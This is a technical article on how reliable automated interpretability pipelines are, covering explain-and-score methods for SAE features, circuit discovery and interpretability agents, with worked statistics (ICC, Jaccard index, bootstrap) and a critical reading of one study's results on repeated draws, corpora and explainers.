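# Robustness and hyperparameter sensitivity of automated interpretability pipelines

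## What automated interpretability pipelines do and which choices they contain

Automated interpretability uses algorithms and language models to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers first did this by hand, looking at the texts that made one unit respond, guessing at a pattern and testing the guess. Networks now have too many parts for that. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and newer methods split a model's activity into millions of smaller pieces that all need labels. So researchers label the parts with a pipeline, a sequence of programs and prompts that runs on each one. The pipeline's builders must choose the text, models, prompts and cut-offs, and the labels depend partly on these choices.

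### Neurons, attention heads and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given token, usually close to zero and occasionally large. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a set of weights that add up to one, which determine how much information it takes from that token and each earlier one. A "previous-token head" puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one.

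Single neurons are awkward to label because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to copy the larger model's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form. With x for the list of activations at one layer, and with the letters simplified, it reads:

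h = ReLU(Ex + a)  and  x̂ = Dh + b

The encoder matrix E maps x to a longer list of numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero to give h, and the decoder matrix D uses h to reconstruct x approximately as x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in h, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them above zero. The columns of D have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging D without changing x̂.

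Each entry of h is a feature. Its value on a token is the feature's activation, and the matching column of D is the direction in the model that the feature represents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) labels features from SAEs that have as many as 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 non-zero at once. SAE training does not produce these labels.

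### Explain and score

The most common pipeline generates descriptions of parts of a model and then scores them. It goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 both to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and to score the descriptions. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), they ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. Most descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

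In a July 2024 blog post, the open-source research group EleutherAI gave a small example of the procedure for SAE features. The first step is to run the model over a body of text, the corpus, and record where each feature is active. One feature in the example is active on the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Next, a language model, the explainer, receives these passages with the active tokens marked and writes a description, perhaps "common idioms". A scorer, which may be the same language model, then receives the description and other passages and predicts where the feature will be active. The closer the predictions are to the recorded activity, the higher the description's score.

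What counts as close depends on the scoring method. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods using SAEs for two open language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B.

Simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, is the oldest. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values p and the actual values q:

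r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²]

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for useless predictions. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the scorer has to predict the pattern of activity but not its scale. Because most features are inactive on most text, a random sample may contain no activity to predict, so researchers usually add the texts with the strongest activations. This method can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the description "the word stop", a scorer would predict activity on every "stop" and could still reach a high correlation.

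The same name can also refer to different tasks, so "simulation scores" from two papers may measure different things. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation token by token, but in their appendix they prompt for one number per text.

Detection is easier for the scorer, which only has to decide whether a whole passage activates the feature. EleutherAI's test set for each feature has 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages that do not activate it. Van der Ben and colleagues use the ten strongest passages and ten random ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half; guessing gives 0.5. When the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of activating passages it accepts and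 the share of non-activating passages it rejects. Detection also has trouble with the "stop" feature, because few random passages contain the word "stop". A scorer given the over-broad description therefore rejects nearly all of them and does almost as well as one given the correct description.

Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. In a passage about Scotland being boring but having more to it "than meets the eye", correct marks enclose the idiom and incorrect ones might enclose "boring". EleutherAI built 70 such passages per feature, 50 with correct marks and 20 with marks on randomly chosen tokens where the feature was inactive. A description that names the right tokens but misses the context they need can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues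 recommend running both. But when EleutherAI's researchers checked the answers by hand, they found that the scorer had failed to recognise the incorrect marks, so an accurate description can still get a poor fuzzing score.

Purity, introduced in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), reverses the test. A language model rates ordinary passages for how clearly they express the described concept (0 for absent, 1 for partly present, 2 for clearly present), and the pipeline discards passages rated 1. It then ranks the rest by the feature's activation and checks whether the concept passages rank highest. The score is the average precision, Σ(rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁)pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of concept passages among the top j and rⱼ is the share of all concept passages found by that point. For example, if three of five passages express the concept and they rank first, second and fourth, precision at those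 places is 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92. If the two unrelated passages outrank all three, purity drops to 0.48. *FADE* shows a feature that reacts strongly to the word "each" but scores low because it also reacts to many unrelated words. Unlike detection, purity has no fixed chance level. A random ranking scores roughly the share of concept passages in the sample, so the score depends on the mix of passages.

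### Automated circuit discovery

Explain-and-score pipelines examine one part of a model at a time, while circuit discovery starts from something the whole model does and looks for the parts responsible. In a much-studied case, the language model GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The method treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them (MLPs), and an edge connects two nodes wherever the output of one feeds into the other. The researcher also needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. The algorithm then runs the first prompt again but substitutes the value from the second prompt along one edge, which researchers call activation patching. The edge's score is how far the model's preference for "Mary" falls. The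 algorithm scores every edge this way and keeps those above a cut-off as the circuit.

Suppose three edges score 0.90, 0.20 and 0.03. For the same model and measurements, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a circuit with one edge, 0.1 gives two and 0.01 gives three.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a human-made circuit as its reference for the Mary-and-John task. This circuit contains 18 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, in six groups with different functions. Circuit discovery only lists the parts, so a person or program still has to find out what each one does.

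### Agents that run their own experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model with access to tools for experimenting on another model. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, the best-known early example. A 2023 predecessor, built by some of the same researchers, could explore only through text. MAIA used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to study neurons in vision models. It could fetch the 15 images that most activated a neuron, generate new images and edit existing ones, and it wrote short Python programs to combine these steps. If a neuron seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA could compare its activations for a bow tie on a pet and one on a child, then revise its hypothesis.

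Haklay and colleagues apply the same loop to the heads and MLPs of known circuits. In each round, Claude Opus 4.1 analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests the next experiments. For a head in the Mary-and-John circuit, the agent might hypothesise that the head depends on verbs of giving. To test this, it writes a new prompt such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" and examines what the head does on that prompt. The run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. On average, each component took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls.

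Other agents also have a hard limit. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA that is told to conclude after 25 rounds. *From Input to Output* (2026) applies the approach to SAE features with an agent called DAFI, which refines its descriptions over several rounds.

Instead of using an agent, a pipeline can have a language model write a one-shot explanation, in a single pass from fixed evidence. The advantage of an agent is that it can run experiments to look for cases that would refute its first guess, though it can also look for cases that confirm it. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. Agents also add a source of variation that a fixed pipeline does not have, because two runs that start from different guesses will gather different evidence.

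### Which choices should matter

Some settings in these pipelines are arbitrary. For example, a random seed may decide which ten of the hundred passages that most strongly activate a feature are shown to the explainer, but the feature's meaning doesn't depend on the seed. Nor does it depend on how a description is worded, as long as the sense stays the same. Score changes caused only by these choices are noise.

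The choice of corpus can affect a feature's score, and it determines which features a pipeline can label. A feature for Python syntax has little to respond to in an encyclopedia, so a low score there may reflect what the feature responds to. For the 131,000-feature SAE of Google's Gemma 2 9b, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features were never active over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web text. On the Pile, an older and more mixed collection closer to that SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

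The type of intervention has a similar effect in circuit work. Substituting values from a second prompt shows which connections carry the difference between "Mary" and "John". Setting the same values to zero shows which connections the model relies on for any purpose, which may include ones that only keep the sentence grammatical. The two interventions can therefore produce different circuits without either being wrong.

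It is harder to say whether the choice of explainer is arbitrary. Van der Ben and colleagues treat it as arbitrary, which is fair for the two they compare, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, because these models have similar ability. But replacing a weak explainer with a strong one should improve the descriptions.

Reliability is whether a result repeats when arbitrary choices change, and validity is whether the result is true of the model. Researchers measure reliability with statistics such as the intraclass correlation (the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between features) and the Jaccard index (the overlap between two sets of selected features). A score that changes with the seed cannot support a claim about the model, but a reliable result can still be invalid. For example, an explainer that always receives the same 20 passages for the "stop" feature may repeatedly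 give the same wrong explanation, "the word stop".

High scores do not guarantee that a description is valid. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audits the GPT-4 descriptions from Bills and colleagues. Among the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment, the descriptions had a precision of only 0.64, so more than a third of the activations they predicted did not occur. Human labels can also be unreliable. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts from the Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases.

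The table lists the main choices, with settings from published pipelines. Temperature controls how randomly a language model samples the next token.

| Choice | Settings in use | What a change should do |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 for Paulo and colleagues; 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, mainly from the Pile, for van der Ben and colleagues | Changes the question: which kind of text the description has to cover |
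| Number and selection of examples | 40 from across the activation range for Paulo and colleagues; the 10 strongest for van der Ben and colleagues | Selection changes the question (all activity or only the strongest); extra examples of the same kind should only reduce noise |
| Random seed | Five draws of 10 passages from the 100 strongest for van der Ben and colleagues | Nothing |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 70b for Paulo and colleagues; Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini for van der Ben and colleagues | Little, between models of similar ability |
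| Scorer | Llama 3 70b for EleutherAI; Gemini Flash for van der Ben and colleagues | Little, between models of similar ability |
| Prompt | A description of one or two sentences, or of at most 10 words, for van der Ben and colleagues | Nothing if only the wording changes; a length limit changes the task |
| Temperature | 1 for the text that Paulo and colleagues generate to test interventions | Changes the spread between runs; the typical result should hold |
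| Thresholds | A feature counts as active above 0.1 in Pythia-160M and above 100 in Apertus-8B for van der Ben and colleagues | Changes which features, or which edges of a circuit, are included |
| Type of intervention | A value from another prompt for Haklay and colleagues; a neuron's own value times a factor for Puri and colleagues | Changes the question |
| Candidate explanations | Three to five per round for Haklay and colleagues | Little, once the candidates include a good one |
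| Iteration cap | 25 rounds in *AnyBottle* | Nothing, if the agent has finished before the cap |
| Stopping rule | A final hypothesis with no further experiments for Haklay and colleagues | Changes how much evidence is enough |
| Aggregation | The average over 15 groupings from three analyses for Haklay and colleagues; the number of neurons scoring at least 0.8 for OpenAI | Changes the question: typical quality or the number of good descriptions |

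## How to measure whether results repeat

To test whether a result repeats, researchers run the pipeline several times, change one choice between runs and compare the outputs. The appropriate statistic depends on the type of output. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores for a fixed set of features, and the Jaccard index suits lists of top features and sets of circuit edges. Free-text explanations must be compared by meaning, which is harder to quantify.

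### Scores

The ICC is a share of variance:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Between-feature variance measures how much features' long-run average scores differ, while within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-feature variance divided by the sum of the two. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.03, the ICC is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. Scores from two runs would then correlate at about 0.25, so a feature that does well in one run is only slightly more likely than others to do well in the next.

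Averaging several runs raises the ICC. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the ICC of an average over m runs:

ICCₘ = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Averaging nine draws with a single-draw ICC of 0.25 gives an ICC of 2.25/3, or 0.75. Averaging leaves the between-feature variance at 0.01 but divides the noise variance by nine, to about 0.0033. An ICC near zero rises more slowly, and starting from 0.03 it takes 97 draws to reach 0.75. The 0.75 applies only to nine-draw averages, so someone who reruns the pipeline with one draw still gets scores with an ICC of 0.25.

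The formula assumes that noise is independent across draws. If every draw uses the same scorer, and that scorer always misjudges a certain feature, averaging will not remove the error, and the ICC will count it as a lasting difference between features.

The ICC can be low even when scores have little noise, because it depends only on the ratio of the noise to the spread of the features' true scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, rewrite it as 1/(1 + (σᵥ/σᵣ)²), where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the noise and σᵣ is that of the true scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, which is small for most purposes, the ICC is 0.96 when the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, but 0.20 when the features nearly all score alike, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A tester can therefore raise the ICC by adding some features that always score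 badly, without making any single score more dependable.

The spread of scores across features affects ICC comparisons between scoring methods. In the repeated draws that van der Ben and colleagues ran on Pythia-160M, the standard deviation across features was 0.05 to 0.06 for detection scores and 0.21 to 0.35 for simulation scores. The same amount of noise would therefore lower the ICC much more for detection than for simulation. Reporting the within-feature standard deviation next to the ICC helps, because it is in the units of the score.

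### Shifts and negative estimates

There are several versions of the ICC, and they can disagree completely about the same data. Here are invented scores for three features in two draws:

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The draws rank the features identically, but every score is 0.2 higher in draw 2. The simplest version, ICC(1,1), uses two quantities. B is the number of draws, m, times the variance of the features' averages, and W is the average variance within a feature:

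ICC(1,1) = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

Here B and W are both 0.02, so ICC(1,1) is 0. This version has no term for a shift that affects a whole draw, so it treats the shift as noise.

ICC(2,1) separates the shift from the remaining noise but keeps both in the denominator:

ICC(2,1) = feature variance / (feature variance + shift variance + noise variance)

To estimate these variances, let C be n times the variance of the draws' averages, where n is the number of features. Let E be the mean square left after subtracting the feature and draw effects. The feature variance is then (B − E)/m, the shift variance is (C − E)/n and the noise variance is E. In the example, these are 0.01, 0.02 and 0, so ICC(2,1) is 0.33. ICC(3,1) is 1 because its denominator leaves out the shift variance.

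ICC(2,1) measures agreement, meaning whether the scores themselves match, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency, meaning whether features keep their order and spacing. Comparing a score with another paper's requires agreement, but consistency is enough for choosing the best features within one run.

The gap can be large in real data too. *Intraclass Correlation*, a textbook chapter, reprints the scores that four raters gave to six subjects. The raters' averages ranged from 2.5 to 7.67, and the three formulas give 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71 for the same scores.

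If draw 2 in the example had been 0.3 higher instead of 0.2, ICC(1,1) would have been −0.38. The estimate subtracts W from B, so it is negative when W exceeds B, even though a share of variance cannot be negative. This can happen by chance, especially with few features, or because of a shift. The lowest possible value is −1/(m − 1), which is −0.25 for five draws.

Van der Ben and colleagues interpret their negative ICCs for repeated draws as evidence that the rankings are less consistent than chance. But Liljequist and colleagues treat a negative ICC(1,1) as a chance underestimate of a value that cannot be below zero. Part of the negative result here probably comes from shifts in the mean simulation score between draws, which ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws on Pythia-160M. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, removing these shifts would raise the ICC from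 −0.02 to roughly 0.12, which is still very low.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three versions of the ICC. If they nearly match, there is no important shift and ICC(1,1) is fine. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), there is a shift, and the tester should report those two instead of ICC(1,1). The ratio C/E provides a significance test for the shift, but with many features the test will detect shifts too small to matter. With 250 features, a shift whose standard deviation is a tenth of the noise's gives an expected ratio of 3.5, compared with 1 for no shift.

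The names of the ICC versions can also be ambiguous. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, distinguished six forms, and Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their ICC(2,1) as a "two-way mixed" model with fixed conditions, which usually describes ICC(3,1). Papers can avoid this ambiguity by printing the formula.

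All versions need the same features in every run. Two separately trained SAEs have different features, so van der Ben and colleagues compare the two sets of scores with Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation. Means of 0.65 and 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10 give a d of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. Cohen's d measures only the difference between the two groups as a whole.

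### Lists of top features

Researchers often use scores to choose a few features for closer study, so they need to know whether another run would choose the same ones. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten features that have five in common score 5/15, or 0.33, which looks low to anyone who expects the percentage of shared items (50%).

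Some overlap happens by chance. Two random lists of k = 10 features drawn from the same 250 share 0.4 features on average, because each feature on one list has a 10/250 chance of being on the other. For N features, van der Ben and colleagues calculate the chance Jaccard index as k/(2N − k), which is 10/490, or about 0.02, in this example. Lift is the observed index divided by the chance index. A lift of 1 is chance level, and the largest possible lift here is about 49, since identical lists have a Jaccard index of 1.

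Lift is meant to make results comparable between pools of different sizes, but its maximum depends on the pool size N and the list length k, so readers need both to interpret it. The maximum is 23 for lists of ten from 120 features and 9 for lists of 50 from 250 features. A lift of 8 is therefore mediocre for the lists of ten but nearly perfect for the lists of 50.

A single pair of short lists is also weak evidence. If two lists of ten share one feature, the lift is 2.6, and about a third of random pairs share at least one. Averaging over many pairs helps, but the pairs are not independent, because five draws make ten pairs and each draw is in four of them.

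Tied scores can also distort the result. When a scorer gives yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten random passages, the detection score can only change in steps of 0.05, so many of the 250 features will have the same score. If the program breaks ties by feature number, it will tend to pick the same features each time, which makes the lists look more stable than they are. Breaking ties at random, several times, avoids this.

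### Circuits

The Jaccard index works the same way for the edges of a circuit. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have eight distinct edges between them, so they score 6/8, or 0.75. If they share five, they score 5/9, or 0.56. No score in between is possible for circuits of this size, so a single edge near the cut-off may account for the whole drop. Two 100-edge circuits that share 99 edges score 99/101, or 0.98.

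Circuit size also affects the overlap score. If a looser cut-off adds seven edges to a seven-edge circuit and removes none, the two circuits score 0.5 even though the larger one contains all of the smaller one. A tester who wants to know whether the method finds different edges should compare circuits of equal size.

Two circuits can also share few edges and still reproduce the model's behavior equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore report the circuit error together with the Jaccard index. This is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. To describe how much the error varies between circuits, they use its mean, its variance and its coefficient of variation:

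CV = standard deviation / mean

The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, can make a method that finds better circuits look less stable just because its average error is smaller. Errors of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so their CV is 0.17. Errors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 have the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.03, so their CV is 0.67.

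The coefficient of variation (CV) is less suited to explanation scores because it requires a meaningful zero. Simulation scores can be negative, and a mean close to zero makes the CV very large. If detection scores have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the CV is 0.08, but measuring the same scores from their chance level of 0.5 raises it to 0.42. The standard deviation alone is safer for both kinds of score.

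### Resampling the data

Often a tester has only one dataset and wants to know how much the result would change with another. The bootstrap simulates new datasets by drawing items from the original with replacement until each new dataset is the same size, so some items appear more than once and others are missing. Méloux and colleagues made 100 such datasets, ran the entire circuit discovery pipeline on each and compared the circuits in pairs. Rerunning the entire pipeline is important because a small change in an edge's average score can move the edge across the cut-off and change the circuit.

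Suppose an edge scores 0.4 on one of four prompts and 0 on the others. Its average score is 0.1, which is above a cut-off of 0.05, so the edge is included in the circuit. But a bootstrap dataset of four prompts has a (3/4)⁴, or 0.32, probability of leaving out the prompt on which the edge scored 0.4. The edge will therefore be missing from about a third of the bootstrap circuits, a sign that its inclusion depends on a single prompt.

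Subsampling draws fewer items than the dataset contains, without replacement, so no item appears twice. It suits tests of an explainer better than bootstrapping does, because a bootstrap sample of ten passages contains only six or seven different ones on average, which would give the explainer less evidence than in a normal run. Van der Ben and colleagues use subsampling.

The size of a subsample affects how stable the result looks. Any two subsamples of 90 prompts from a set of 100 share at least 80 prompts, and the standard deviation of an average across such subsamples is only a third of what it would be across new sets of 100. Subsamples of 50 give an average about the same spread as new sets of 100 would. For a less smooth result, such as a circuit, they may exaggerate the instability because each run uses only half the data.

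Both methods are limited to the original dataset. If every prompt uses the template "When Mary and John went to the store", resampling cannot show whether the circuit changes with a different sentence structure. If the dataset contains ten near-copies of each of ten sentences, the tester should resample each group of copies as a unit. Otherwise, the data will seem more varied than they are.

Testers can also bootstrap the features to put a confidence interval around an ICC. Each resampled feature has to keep its full row of scores, because shuffling scores between features would destroy the within-feature agreement that the ICC measures.

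### Comparing several choices at once

Testing one choice at a time shows whether it matters, and variance decomposition estimates how much each choice contributes. Van der Ben and colleagues write a score as a sum:

score = overall mean + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + architecture

Each term after the mean is a random effect, so the model treats the four corpora, for example, as a sample from a wider population of corpora and estimates how much scores would vary across that population. In the three-feature table above, the feature variance was 0.01 and the draw variance 0.02, so features account for a third of the total variance.

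Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is the usual way to estimate these variances. It finds the variances that make the observed differences between scores most probable, and accounts for the mean being estimated from the same data. For scores of 0.4 and 0.6, REML gives a variance of 0.02, while ordinary maximum likelihood gives 0.01 because it treats the mean of 0.5 as if it were known in advance.

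The estimates are most trustworthy in a fully crossed design, which runs every combination of settings. Four corpora, five draws and two explainers make 40 combinations for each feature. To save money, van der Ben and colleagues mostly varied one choice while holding the others fixed, so their data cover only some combinations, and they call their estimates approximate. If both explainers ran only on the Pile, for example, the data could not show that one was better on source code but no different on ordinary prose, and the estimated explainer variance would apply only to the Pile.

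Variance estimates are also unreliable when only a few settings are tested. With two explainers, the explainer variance is estimated from a single difference. Even if that difference were known exactly and explainers followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the variance would run from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. The estimate also depends on which settings are tested. For example, replacing a corpus of source code with a second encyclopedia would probably shrink the corpus variance.

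Percentages also depend on what the total includes. In van der Ben and colleagues' published results, the shares for corpus, draw, explainer, paraphrase and architecture add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features or for unexplained noise. A 50% share for draws is therefore half of the variance from those five sources, but less than half of all the variance in scores.

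### Explanations

Two descriptions can use different words for the same idea, so counting shared words is of little use. A common alternative is embedding similarity. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

For a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), this is 0.6. Van der Ben and colleagues used this measure and BERTScore, which compares the descriptions token by token using context-dependent embeddings. The two measures gave similar results.

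Both can miss important differences. "The word stop" and "the word stop after don't or won't" are close in wording and topic, but they predict activity in different places. Raw similarity scores are also hard to interpret, because descriptions by the same explainer share a style and many embedding models give fairly high scores to any two English sentences. On Pythia-160M, descriptions of the same feature from different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. Judging whether that is high requires the average for descriptions of different features, but van der Ben and colleagues compare only descriptions of the same feature.

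Scores can vary even when the descriptions are very similar. In a study by van der Ben and colleagues, five draws for one feature produced almost identical descriptions, with a similarity of 0.96. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the wording barely changed, they attribute the variation in simulation scores to the passages used for scoring.

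A more direct method is judged equivalence, in which a person or a language model decides whether two descriptions mean the same thing. The judge should answer a concrete question, such as whether any passage fits one description but not the other, without knowing which run produced which description. Some pairs should have known answers, either paraphrases that should count as equivalent or descriptions of unrelated features that should not. The judge's error rate on these pairs shows how far to trust its other answers. A language model judge should preferably not be the model that wrote the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues give a similar warning about their own paraphrase test, in which Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them.

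The tester can also compare what the descriptions predict by giving both to the same scorer with the same passages and counting how often the answers match. Suppose that, out of 20 passages, the scorer accepts six with one description and five with the other, and that four of these are the same. The answers match on 17 of the 20 passages, or 85%, but 13 of those matches are passages the scorer rejects with both descriptions. Among the seven passages accepted with at least one description, the overlap is only 4/7, or 0.57. As with detection scores, the result also depends on which passages the test includes.

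## Varying the text samples, the explainer and the wording

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much explain-and-score results depend on the passages, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. They varied one choice at a time and compared the resulting score differences with those between SAE architectures. They conclude that pipeline choices together matter more than architecture. Their experiments show that new passages can reorder the features almost completely, but the comparison with architecture is less certain. Their most dramatic result, for repeated draws, may partly reflect how they made the draws.

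### The experiments

The study covers layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Apertus-8B. Most runs use a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, averaging 160 per token.

| Choice varied | Settings |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, on which the SAEs were trained; C4, a collection of cleaned web text; Wikipedia; source code from GitHub |
| Draw | Five random selections of 10 passages from the 100 that most activate the feature |
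| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, given the same 10 strongest passages |
| Wording | The original description and three paraphrases, scored on the same passages |
| Architecture | BatchTopK; a standard ReLU SAE; Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of features so that the smaller groups also work alone |

Gemini Flash scored every description. It also wrote the descriptions, except where GPT-4o mini was the explainer being tested. The experiments took about 46,000 language model calls.

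Each corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, too little text for many features. Of the 2,000 features sampled from the Apertus-8B SAE, only 264 passed the activity threshold in at least one corpus. Requiring a full set of ten activating passages cut that number to 130. On Pythia-160M, the same requirement reduced the number from 258 to 143.

The researchers therefore kept features with fewer passages, and some descriptions may be based on a single example. Requiring more passages would give the explainer more evidence but exclude rarely active features, so the average score would cover a different set of features.

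### Repeated draws

Simulation scores were the least repeatable. Their ICC across draws was −0.021 on Pythia-160M and −0.049 on Apertus-8B, so a feature's score in one draw barely predicts its score in the next. Paraphrasing the descriptions while keeping the same passages gave ICCs of 0.860 and 0.930. Randomness in the scorer's answers would affect both tests, so most of the instability must come from the passages.

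For one Pythia-160M feature, the explainer described formal or technical writing in all five draws, but the simulation score ranged from −0.32 to 0.71. For an Apertus-8B feature, the descriptions varied among proper nouns, biographical information and technical terms, and the scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.53.

Part of the problem may be that the scorer gives only one number per passage and rates too few passages. Even if its ratings are unrelated to the feature's activity, the correlation between them will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 for 10 passages and 0.23 for 20. The observed spread across Pythia-160M features, 0.21 to 0.35, is about what chance alone would produce. Scoring each description on more passages should reduce this noise.

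The average scores in each draw suggest a separate problem:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
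| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

The average simulation scores over the 239 Pythia-160M features differ by more than 0.6 between draws, so something must have changed for all features at once. If the program had chosen passages independently for each feature, luck would mostly have cancelled out and the averages would differ by only a few hundredths. The averages for Apertus-8B follow almost the same pattern, even though it is a different model with different features.

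A shared random seed could have this effect. Suppose draw 4 takes the 70th, 12th and 55th strongest passages, in that order, for every feature. If the scorer tends to give higher numbers to passages near the start of its prompt, the order alone could raise or lower every correlation in that draw. This is a guess, but shuffling the scorer's passages separately for each feature would be an easy test. If the draws' averages then become similar, the order was responsible.

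The shared shift does not explain all of the instability. Without it, the ICC would still be very low on Apertus-8B (about 0.04), as it would on Pythia-160M.

The draw experiment also seems to be a harder test than the standard pipeline. Simulation scores averaged 0.19 across the five draws on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.705 for the Pile in the corpus experiment, which used the ten strongest passages. So the near-zero ICC may not apply to a pipeline that always uses the strongest passages.

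### Different corpora

On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.705 on the Pile, 0.674 on C4, 0.663 on Wikipedia and 0.567 on source code. Some of this variation may reflect real specialisation. The explainer described one feature as relating to bacteria and infections on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia and computer viruses on source code. The feature's simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, which suggests that it is a broad "virus or infection" feature whose description depends on the text given to the explainer.

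But specialisation should matter less between similar corpora, and the Pile and C4 both contain a lot of web text. The researchers expected average scores to differ most between the least similar corpora, but most differences were about the same size.

The top-ten feature lists also differ between corpora. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the published lift implies only about two shared features in total across all six pairs of the four corpora, while chance would give about three. Even if both were in the Pile–C4 pair, those two lists would share only two of their ten features.

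Some of this reshuffling may be harmless. Simulation scores cannot exceed 1 and average 0.705 on the Pile, so many features may have similar scores near the top. If 30 features score between 0.95 and 0.99, tiny changes in score determine which ten make the list, even though all 30 have good descriptions. Lists based on detection scores were more stable, with each pair of lists sharing an average of about two features on Pythia-160M and four on Apertus-8B.

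In the published examples, the explainer may also sometimes describe the corpus instead of the feature. On source code, it described three features from two different models in nearly the same way, as assembly language and its comments. On the Pile, it had described one of them as product descriptions and the other two as titles and headings. The code passages that most activate these features may all be assembly language even if the features do not detect it. Showing the explainer code passages that do not activate a feature would help it distinguish what the feature detects from what is common in the corpus.

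### Different explainers and paraphrases

Changing the explainer affected the average scores much less. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.740 for Gemini Flash's descriptions and 0.753 for GPT-4o mini's. On Apertus-8B, the averages were 0.672 and 0.709, respectively. These scores show no sign that Gemini Flash, as the scorer, favored its own descriptions.

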